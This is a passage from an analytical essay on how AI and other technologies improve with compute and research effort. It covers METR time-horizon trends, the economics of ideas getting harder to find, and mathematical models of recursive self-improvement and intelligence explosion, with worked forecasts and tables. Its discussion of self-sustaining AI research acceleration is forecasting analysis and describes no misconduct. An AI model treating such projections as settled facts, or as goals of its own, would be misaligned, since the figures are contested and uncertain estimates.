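Whitfill and colleagues tested the model's returns curve, F, more directly. If F is a power law, models that share the same algorithms should lie on a straight line when compute and horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The test used two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size and training compute. Most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. A single slope for both families accounted for 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95 per cent after adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided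 compute between model size and training text.

This is reasonable support, but it comes from only two families and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The points also levelled off somewhat at the top, and a curve that allows for diminishing returns fitted slightly better, at 97 per cent.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In their model, AI systems reach 50 per cent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend would predict. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. The longest tasks are delayed most because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. If they assume the diminishing returns that fitted the two families better, the delay at 50 per cent reliability rises from two years to seven even for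 one-week tasks.

The forecast depends on Whitfill and colleagues' explicit assumption that only compute limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems do so much research that algorithms improve ever faster even without more compute. Adding AI researchers to the model could therefore change the forecast a great deal, but adding human researchers changes it little, since halving the growth of compute would still slow the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent.

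### Does the faster growth fit the model?

If the horizon now doubles every four months instead of every seven, the model requires research compute to grow 1.75 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. At OpenAI's historical ratio, compute growth would have to rise from about 3.3-fold to 8-fold a year.

The faster trend also makes the model's starting point out of date. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Counting from February 2026, doubling every seven months would lead to one-month tasks in the spring of 2028, before the projected slowdown has much effect. Doubling every four months would lead to them in the spring of 2027. The starting value matters at least as much as the pace, because its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours moves the four-month forecast from the autumn of 2027 at the low end to the summer of 2026 at the high end.

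METR's study of Anthropic partly tests the model. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If so, the model left out an input that was already important.

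The finding is at most a partial refutation. Rodriguez says METR ruled out more computing power as an explanation, but the statement quoted by The Indian Express covers only training compute. Compute for experiments is a separate input in the model, and faster growth in it could also have sped up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

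The faster trend in time horizons probably has more than one cause, because it began in 2024, well before the change at Anthropic. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that year, and a new training method like that could raise the horizon quickly for a while without changing its long-run relation to compute. The projection for 2033 is therefore best read as a forecast of what happens if growth in compute slows and AI can't substitute for the missing compute.

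### Human time as a unit

Hours of human work are easier to interpret than index points, but they are still a chosen unit. Doubling the time a task takes a human needn't always make it harder for an AI system by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

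This could exaggerate the recent acceleration, because leading models crossed the easy stretch around 2024, but it can't explain most of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. The horizon therefore doubled about every 113 days, although two noisy estimates aren't enough to determine the rate precisely.

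Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the level of the time horizon more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's strongest professionals tended to get the hardest tasks, a bias that remains untested.

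The horizon also depends on which people METR compares AI systems with. It uses professionals who are new to the project, like a recent hire or a freelancer. According to Naam, someone who already knows the code could finish up to about ten times faster. An eight-hour horizon could therefore correspond to less than an hour of that person's work.

### Higher reliability and real work

A model that fails half the time is of limited use unless someone can easily check its work. In the step-accuracy formula, the tasks a model completes 80 per cent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The gap is larger in practice. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon on METR's tasks at four hours, while its 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours.

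The gap appears to be larger still in everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives agents' estimated success rates on tasks inside the company for two bands of task length. Fitting a logistic curve to these rates gives a rough estimate of the implied horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
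| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80 per cent horizon barely changed. The 80 per cent figures are much less certain because they extend the curve far below two hours. But Naam used another method and got similar values, with 80 per cent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools) and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times too long, respectively, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

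Differences between tasks probably explain much of this pattern. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those involving writing code to run finished models. If an agent reliably does some types of work and reliably fails at others, its overall success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, and may be below 80 per cent even on short tasks. Naam is right that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do reliably in such work. His conclusion that progress is much slower than forecast holds better for 80 per cent reliability than for 50 per cent.

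On METR's own tasks, the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. But those tasks are unusually tidy. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that software can score all of them automatically, none involves working with other agents, and very few penalise mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since success on OpenAI's internal tasks has also risen, but the features he lists are a good reason not to apply the horizon in hours to other jobs.

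Time horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR reports similar exponential trends at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A forecaster might reasonably assume a similar doubling time in a new field, but would need to measure the starting horizon.

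### The cost of a longer run

Time horizons also leave out the cost of each attempt, as Ord objected. METR limits the number of tokens an agent can use, but checks that the limit doesn't hurt the agent's performance. If agents complete longer tasks partly by using more compute on each attempt, some of the growth in the horizon comes from higher spending. Whitfill and colleagues' compute estimates exclude the compute used to run finished models, so they may have attributed to research compute some gains that came from running models for longer.

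At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. The increase could come from more runs per person rather than more expensive runs. The cost of each run affects the value of a longer horizon. When the length of task an agent can complete doubles, replacing an hour of human work costs the same as before if the cost of a run also doubles, and twice as much if it quadruples.

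## When the output is used to produce more input

In most of the cases so far, the input grew for reasons that had little to do with the output. Better chess programs didn't make computers faster, and more accurate forecasts didn't help design NOAA's next computer. AI research is different because an AI system that helps researchers becomes part of the input for its successor. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much each improvement adds to research and how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Economists have measured the second factor for many technologies.

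### What research effort buys

The 2017 working paper of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research productivity in many fields, defining it as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so money spent on equipment counts as the number of researchers it could have paid for. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially forever, as many models of economic growth assume.

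| Field | Output | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Productivity growth | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Computer chips | Growth in transistor density | 1971 to 2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn | Growth in yield per acre | 1969 to 2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat | Growth in yield per acre | 1969 to 2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
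| Heart disease | Years of life saved | 1968 to 2011 | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Breast cancer | Years of life saved | 1975 to 2006 | 6-fold | 8-fold |
| Listed US firms | Sales growth | Three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold |

Research productivity fell in nearly every case, but the size of the fall depends on which research is included. For chips, the fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold across definitions of the industry's research. For corn, it is 52-fold, or 12-fold if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. Under that broader definition, research productivity for cotton rose.

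For medicine, the input is the number of publications about a disease, or only those reporting clinical trials. Each breast cancer trial was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but less than one by 2006. Research productivity for cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so discoveries in a field may get easier before they get harder.

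The evidence from firms is broader but weaker. Companies usually grow more slowly as they mature, which would look like falling research productivity even if ideas were no harder to find. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, although Bloom and colleagues still found that research productivity fell six- to eightfold when they relaxed this rule.

### How to count an idea

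The result depends on treating equal percentage improvements as equal amounts of output. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark.

Computer chips show how much the choice matters. Transistor density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, rising about 3 million-fold, and the number of transistors added each year rose by the same factor. Research effort rose only 18-fold, so each researcher became more than 100,000 times as productive, measured in added transistors.

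Percentage growth is still the right measure for asking whether a fixed research effort can sustain Moore's law. It would be a poor measure for life expectancy, which has risen in a nearly straight line in the United States since 1950, by about 1.8 years a decade, so the medical cases use years of life instead.

Patents provide another way to count ideas. A study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) followed the patents of US firms over 45 years. It found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had increased, while the link between a firm's patents and its labour productivity stayed fairly steady. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, slow economic growth is weak evidence that research has become harder. However, firms can divide an invention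 into more patents without inventing more. Measured performance is therefore more useful than patent counts for forecasting chip density or crop yields.

### Have drug approvals recovered?

New drugs are a useful check because they can simply be counted, without assuming exponential growth. The figures Thorstad cites imply that research productivity fell more than 40-fold between the 1950s and the 2000s, halving at least every nine years or so. Bloom and colleagues, who adjust for wages instead of inflation and start in 1970, find an 11-fold fall by 2007, or a halving about every 11 years.

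Research productivity then roughly doubled in the seven years to 2014. It was still five times lower than in 1970, but it would have been 17 times lower if the earlier decline had continued. The numbers of approvals in 2014 and 2015 were among the highest on record.

Seven years is short for an industry in which a drug can take a decade to develop, and counting approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one. But the recovery is hard to explain if researchers were simply running out of discoveries. Changes in methods, regulation or the choice of diseases may also have mattered, so the long decline is an uncertain guide to other fields.

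### Closing the loop

Research effort in all these cases came from people. In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten considered what would happen if machines designed their successors and design were like chess, with exponential growth in the input bringing only linear gains. A machine's intelligence, I, would then improve at a rate proportional to its logarithm:

dI/dt = k·log(I)

For large times T, the solution grows roughly as k·T·log(T). That expression has a rate of change of k·(log T + 1) and a logarithm of log T plus much smaller terms, so the two sides of the equation nearly match. Intelligence therefore grows only a little faster than linearly. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, it rises about 15-fold, compared with tenfold for a straight line.

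A more general version replaces the logarithm with a power:

dI/dt = c·I^r

Here c sets the initial pace, and r is the percentage increase in the rate of improvement for each one per cent increase in intelligence. Separating the variables and integrating gives, for any r other than 1,

I^(1−r) = I₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)·c·t

where I₀ is the starting intelligence. If r is below 1, the right-hand side keeps growing and intelligence rises as a power of time, more slowly than any exponential. If r equals 1, the solution is the exponential I₀·e^(ct). If r is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at

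t* = I₀^(1−r) / ((r − 1)·c)

and intelligence becomes infinite at that time. In the table, intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

| Year | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |
| 40 | 5 | 9 | 55 | – |

The curves are still fairly close after ten years, so a short record of rapid progress can't reliably distinguish them.

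Nothing physical becomes infinite, so an r above 1 has to fall eventually. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The equation is best read as describing growth until some factor outside the equation slows it.

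An explosion in finite time depends less on the choice of unit than exponential growth does. Rescaling can turn a straight line into an exponential, as with Elo ratings. But if intelligence becomes infinite in year 20 on one scale, it does so in year 20 on every scale without a maximum. Forecasters see only the finite part of the curve, though, and its shape still depends on the unit.

### Feedback against rising difficulty

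The economists' measurements can be put into the same form. Bloom and colleagues describe a technology A, improved by S researchers, with the equation

dA/dt = α·A^(1−β)·S

The constant β measures how quickly percentage improvements get harder as the technology advances. When A grows at a steady rate, that rate equals the growth of research effort divided by β. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 7 per cent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the US economy, β is 3.4.

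Of the technologies that clearly got harder to improve, chips therefore had the mildest increase in difficulty, even though their research productivity fell 18-fold. Productivity fell that far because companies added many researchers and improved chips quickly, so they reached the harder improvements sooner.

Now suppose that the technology also does the research, and that the effective number of researchers grows as A^e. Substituting this for S gives

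dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+e)

The exponent r is 1 − β + e, so growth accelerates only if e is greater than β, which means a one per cent improvement in the technology must increase research effort by more than β per cent.

| Technology | β | Effect on research effort needed when the technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | More than 1.15-fold |
| Listed US firms, by sales | 1.1 | More than 2.1-fold |
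| US economy | 3.4 | More than 11-fold |
| Corn, including crop protection | 4.5 | More than 23-fold |

If ideas are getting harder to find, β is above zero. This rules out acceleration from a fixed research effort but does not constrain e. The disagreement about self-improving AI is largely about how e compares with β, and the evidence is much better for β than for e.

### The arguments Thorstad answers

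Thorstad argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improvement will make machine intelligence grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary enough to need unusually strong evidence, and argues that its two leading philosophical defences don't provide it.

Thorstad takes the hypothesis from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His premise is a good reason to expect feedback, but an explosion also requires r to be above 1. Felten's equation, for example, includes feedback but produces growth barely faster than linear.

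The philosopher David Chalmers adds the missing assumption, that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argues that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet this was enough for him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements, so it can't show that the relationship will hold through many generations of systems. The cancer figures support him, since research productivity rose for a decade before it fell.

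Thorstad also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. Intelligence and the ability to design machines are therefore different quantities, and Chalmers needs to show that the two are linked.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the design effort applied to a system by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Harris (2024), in *Summary*, explains that part of his argument relies on the claim that a roughly constant design effort has doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. Suppose that a system begins to add design effort in proportion to its own intelligence, and initially contributes as much as its human designers. Then

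dI/dt = k·I·(1 + I)

with I = 1 at the start and k = ln(2)/18 per month. This closely reproduces Bostrom's figures.

The historical premise is wrong, as Thorstad objects, because the effort devoted to chips wasn't constant. But correcting it changes the result less than one might expect. With the measured β of 0.2 for chips, the equation becomes

dI/dt = k·I^0.8·(1 + I)

and the explosion moves from 18 months to about 23. It disappears only if β is at least 1, or if design effort responds much less than proportionally to intelligence. Thorstad's argument about rising difficulty is therefore not enough to defeat Bostrom's model if AI research is as forgiving as chip design.

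Thorstad's argument about sublinear returns, which relies on the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, is more damaging. If e were as low as their fitted exponents of 0.02 to 0.11, it would be below even the β for chips, so the exponent r would be at most 0.91 and growth would be slower than exponential.

### Is chess a good guide to research?

Those exponents depend on the unit. If chess strength is measured by the odds of winning, its exponent is about 0.6. Combined with the β for chips, that would give an r of 1.4 and an explosion. The exponent for the odds of winning was about 1.25 in the small Hex experiments, which would make the explosion faster still. Nobody has shown that research effort behaves like a rating, the odds of winning or any other measure of play.

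A more basic problem with chess as a model is that a chess program has to use its extra computing power on one decision at a time, and it approaches perfect play. A research organisation can use ten times the computing power to run ten copies of an AI researcher on different projects. If the copies work as well as ten people would, research effort rises tenfold and e is 1, even if none becomes more intelligent. Some would duplicate one another's work or wait for the same equipment, so e is probably below 1.

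The gap that Thorstad finds in Chalmers's argument also weakens Felten's analogy. If Turing's contemporaries could be more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers, chess skill is also uncertain evidence of the ability to design machines. Felten found diminishing returns in machine design very plausible but wrote that nobody could know for sure. His main claim was that the burden of proof is on those who believe in an explosion.

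A commenter on Harris's summary argues from human evolution instead. Human intelligence evolved for simpler purposes, such as using tools and understanding other people, yet it also enabled people to do science. Humans may therefore be close to the least capable beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves. If so, a system's research ability could improve far beyond the human level, but that doesn't determine how fast it would improve.

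### Bottlenecks

Even a strong feedback loop slows down if one necessary step is hard to improve. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects such limits in hardware, where better designs still require mines, factories and electricity. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* adds that physical experiments take time, so a machine that produces excellent hypotheses would still have to wait for the results.

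Another commenter on Harris's summary objects that the supposed bottlenecks in AI aren't independent. Developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that learn from less, or use computing power to generate more. This is a good reason to doubt that any single shortage will stop progress, but substitution takes resources, and it can take more as a shortage gets worse.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues show how a bottleneck can produce a temporary spurt of progress. If a computation has two necessary parts with equal costs, and AI is good at improving only one, progress is fast at first, but the total cost can never fall by more than half. A part may also have its own limit. For example, code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

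The paper also distinguishes the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI systems might improve rapidly at optimising code, where software can check the results, but slowly at work that is harder to check. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate without a comparable acceleration in economic growth.

### Feedback through the economy

In a reply to Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI says he thinks Thorstad overlooks a slower kind of explosion. If AI can do most economically useful work and people can spend the proceeds on more AI workers, standard growth models predict faster-than-exponential growth, even with strongly diminishing returns to research.

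Suppose each AI worker produces A units of output and a fixed share of all output pays for more workers. The number of workers then grows at a rate proportional to A. Any improvement in A raises that growth rate, and the additional workers improve A further. Even a β of 3.4 only delays the acceleration, because the workforce can also grow through reinvestment, not only through better technology.

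Thorstad answered that his paper is about a technological singularity rather than an economic one, and that most economists are sceptical of the latter. Another participant, Matthew Barnett, replied that the two are hard to separate because innovation is the main source of long-run growth. Sevilla's point shows that diminishing returns to research can't rule out acceleration. It gives less support to a singularity within months, because this loop depends on how fast people can build factories, power plants and chips. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than those within AI research.

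They do see a smaller version already at work inside AI companies, where better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power.

### Estimating the return to AI research

The value of e would be 1 if AI systems did all the research and their number doubled whenever the efficiency of algorithms doubled. Growth would then accelerate if the return to research, 1/β, were above 1. This return can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, with both rates on a logarithmic scale.

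Cunningham and colleagues collect the figures for a rough calculation. Staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the other two thirds went to computing power for experiments, research effort grew about 2.8- to 3.2-fold a year. The table shows several estimates of algorithmic progress divided by that growth.

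| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Pretraining, earlier historical study | 3-fold | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.0 to 2.2 |

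Whitfill's forecasting model used a published value of about 0.95, near the middle of this range. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show whether fully automated research would accelerate. Most of the disagreement comes from differing estimates of how fast algorithms have improved.

The higher figures may also overstate the return when computing power is held fixed, as it would be in a software-only explosion. Some of the gains at the frontier appeared only because developers trained larger models, so the lower figures might be a better guide if computing power stopped growing. However, the pretraining figures leave out progress in later stages of training, which has been important recently.

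### Is the loop already strong enough?

The term "recursive self-improvement" has several meanings, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* focuses instead on self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because AI could do all the research and still improve more slowly each year if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

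The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It calculates that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional index point raises AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent. It estimates the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9 per cent, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. It concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but appears to be strengthening.

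The difference between 9 and 15 per cent is larger than it looks because the gains compound. Over 15 points, about a year of progress at the recent rate, 9 per cent a point multiplies research productivity by 3.6, while 15 per cent multiplies it by 8. Both numbers are uncertain, because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them and faster coding speeds up research only if coding was holding it back. The paper calls the calculation rough and doesn't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

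Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. On a logarithmic scale, 9 per cent is about 0.6 of the way to 15 per cent. In a model with constant elasticities, the direct gain from outside inputs therefore produces a further gain of 0.6 times its size, then 0.36 times, and so on. The total approaches 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the direct gain. Progress would eventually be about 2.5 times as fast as without the loop, but would then stop accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise notes that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification.

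METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is later evidence of a strong effect. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the 1.9-fold speed-up, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. A speed-up of that size could occur in a loop still below the threshold or early in a self-sustaining acceleration.

More data on the pace of progress won't easily separate these possibilities while companies keep adding researchers and computing power. A better test would be whether the pace keeps rising when those inputs grow more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish quantities that would help, including the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, how they divide research spending, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They found no public data on the computing power used to run AI researchers, which is one of the most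 important inputs.

Measurements at one company could also miss feedback across the industry. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, sharing improvements can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. Suppose two companies each get a feedback of 0.6 from their own improvements and 0.5 from the other's. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they pass it, because each improvement leads to further improvements totalling 1.1 times its size across the two.

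## Building a base rate and forecasting from it

Few forecasters have a measured returns curve for the technology they are forecasting, so they usually have to borrow one from other technologies. The table lists the best-documented cases. An exponent below 1 means output grew less than proportionally to the input.

| Field | Input and its yearly growth | Output and unit | Fitted shape | What changed the trend |
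|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions examined per second, 38% | Elo rating | +242 per tenfold (exponent 0.05) | Draws and the approach of perfect play |
| Go | Computing power, 95% | Elo rating | +246 per tenfold (exponent 0.05) | Monte Carlo tree search, then neural networks |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Computing power, about 50% | Error in °F | −0.33 per tenfold (exponent 0.04) | No clear break by 2017 |
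| Protein folding | Computation, 145% | Score out of 100 | +6.7 per tenfold (exponent 0.04) | AlphaFold 2's new method |
| BP's oil wells | Computing power, 70% | Success rate | +43 points per tenfold (exponent 0.11) | Easy sites ran out |
| Factoring | Estimated work, 53% | Digits | +19 to +24 per tenfold (exponent 0.045) | Effort grew more slowly after 2009 |
| Hex | Training compute, chosen by the experimenter | Odds of winning | Exponent 1.25 | Perfect play |
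| Connect Four and Pentago | Training compute, chosen by the experimenters | Odds of winning | Exponent 0.55 | Perfect play |
| Language models | Training compute, 4- to 5-fold | Loss | Exponent 0.05 | An unavoidable minimum loss |
| Language models | Effective compute, 12- to 24-fold | Epoch Capabilities Index | +11 to +14 per tenfold | Faster progress since April 2024 |
| AI agents | OpenAI's research compute, 3.3-fold | Time horizon | Exponent 0.45 with algorithms held fixed | Faster growth since 2024 |
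| Computer chips | Research effort, 7% | Transistor density | Exponent 5 | No break by 2014 |
| US economy | Research effort, about 5% | Productivity | Exponent 0.3 | Growth fell by almost half |

For protein folding, the data don't rule out zero growth in computation.

### A base rate that survives a change of unit

Most of these slopes and exponents depend on the choice of unit, so they make an unreliable base rate. A more reliable one uses milestones, meaning improvements that users would notice. In nearly every case, the next milestone took several times as much of the input as the last one, so progress kept its pace only while the input kept multiplying.

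A new unit gives a milestone a new label but doesn't change the input needed to reach it. If a milestone takes M times today's input, and the input grows at a constant rate g, the wait in years is

t = ln(M) / g

This formula doesn't include the shape of the returns curve. Halving the growth rate doubles the wait for every milestone, as long as nothing else improves. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather models with 1-kilometre boxes, 200 vertical levels and 100 variables would need 2,000 times as much computing power. That increase would take 19 years if computing power grows by 48 per cent a year and 42 years if it grows by 20 per cent.

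Computer chips are the clearest exception to the base rate. Each doubling of transistor density took only about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before.

The median exponent depends on which cases a forecaster includes and how their outputs are measured. The table contains thirteen exponents, counting Connect Four and Pentago separately, and only those for chips and Hex exceed 1. Converting the chess and Go ratings into odds leaves that count unchanged but raises the median from 0.11 to 0.45. Using only the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, in their original units, gives a median of 0.05. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that output will grow more slowly than input, but much less confident about how much more slowly.

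### Problems with the sample

Thompson and colleagues chose chess and Go because people had long treated them as tests of computing, and the other three fields for their economic importance. In all five, people kept buying more computing power for decades, which they probably wouldn't have done if it hadn't helped. Fields where it helped little never produced such long records, so the sample probably overstates the typical benefit.

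There is also a bias in the other direction, because computers solved some problems so completely that people stopped measuring progress on them. Nobody plots the accuracy of payroll calculations against computing power, for example, although the early gains must have been enormous. Thompson and colleagues cite 690 examples of high-performance computing, gathered by the research firm Hyperion, to argue that their finding applies more widely. Those examples don't remove either bias, because they come from organisations that had already decided to buy powerful computers.

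The units also make low returns more likely. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, but a drilling success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so even a rise from 1 to 100 per cent would have given an exponent of only 0.38. The protein score has the same upper limit, and on the Elo scale, multiplying the odds of winning by a given factor adds only a fixed number of points. The weather record is the best evidence of the five, because an error can keep halving without reaching a limit on the scale. Its exponent was still only about 0.04, so the choice of scale can't explain all of the low returns.

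The cases aren't independent either, because all five fields used computers that became cheaper through the same advances in chip-making. They therefore provide less evidence than five separate technologies would. Thompson and colleagues report that the cost of computing fell by 51 per cent a year in chess and 117 per cent in Go. A price can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so these are probably gains in computing per dollar. If so, computing per dollar grew faster than the use of computing in both games, and programmers could on average use more computing each year while spending less. These cases are weak evidence about how long people will keep multiplying an input if every tenfold increase costs ten times as much.

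Only the rows on language models and AI agents concern general-purpose systems, and their records are short. A chess program that approaches perfect play has little left to gain, whereas a general system that has mastered one task can still improve at others and may help design its successor. These differences are good reasons to widen a forecast's range, especially upwards, but not to ignore the narrow cases, because language models also needed exponentially growing compute.

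### A forecasting procedure, applied to weather

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Name the output and its unit. In this example, it is the average error in NOAA's three-day forecasts of maximum and minimum temperature, in degrees Fahrenheit. A farmer who wants to harvest before the first frost may care more about how often NOAA fails to predict freezing temperatures, which would need its own curve.

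2. Look for a structural reason for the difficulty curve. For weather, the cost of a finer grid and the growth of small errors in the starting conditions are both reasons to expect further improvements to remain expensive. Without a reason of this kind, a straight line may only reflect two quantities that happened to rise together.

3. Estimate the slope. Here it is about a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power. The slopes for forecasts four to seven days ahead were similar, between 0.30 and 0.36 degrees. The estimate from changes between observations, 0.21 degrees, is a sensible low case.

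4. Forecast the input separately. Thompson and colleagues put the growth of NOAA's computing power at 48 per cent a year in their text and 51 per cent in their regression. At 48 per cent, it rises by 1.7 tenfold steps a decade, and the error falls by about 0.57 degrees. If growth slows to 20 per cent, there are only 0.8 steps a decade and the gain shrinks to about 0.26 degrees.

5. Add algorithmic progress only if the slope leaves it out. The historical slope for weather already includes decades of better models, so a separate allowance would count them twice. A slope from an experiment with a fixed program would need one. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the slope is per tenfold increase in effective compute, so better algorithms belong in the forecast of the input.

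6. Check for ceilings and thresholds. The nine or so tenfold increases that would bring the logarithmic line to zero error would take 53 years at 48 per cent growth and 114 years at 20 per cent, so the limit is not a serious problem for a ten-year forecast. A possible threshold is a grid of about 1 kilometre, fine enough to represent the largest storm clouds directly.

7. Leave some probability for a change of method. Machine-learned models such as GraphCast could change both the cost and the accuracy of forecasts. A forecaster who expects 20 per cent growth, and sees a one-in-four chance that new methods will double the pace, should give a three-in-four chance of a gain near 0.26 degrees and a one-in-four chance of a gain near 0.52. The average, 0.33 degrees, would describe neither outcome.

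The observed error fell by 0.62 degrees a decade between 1972 and 2017, close to the calculated 0.57. The two should be close because the slope comes from largely the same data. The next table starts from the 2017 error of 3.0 degrees and gives the forecast error ten years later.

| Growth in computing power per year | Logarithmic returns, ⅓°F per tenfold | Logarithmic returns, 0.21°F per tenfold | Power law |
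|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 2.43°F | 2.64°F | 2.61°F |
| 20% | 2.74°F | 2.83°F | 2.81°F |

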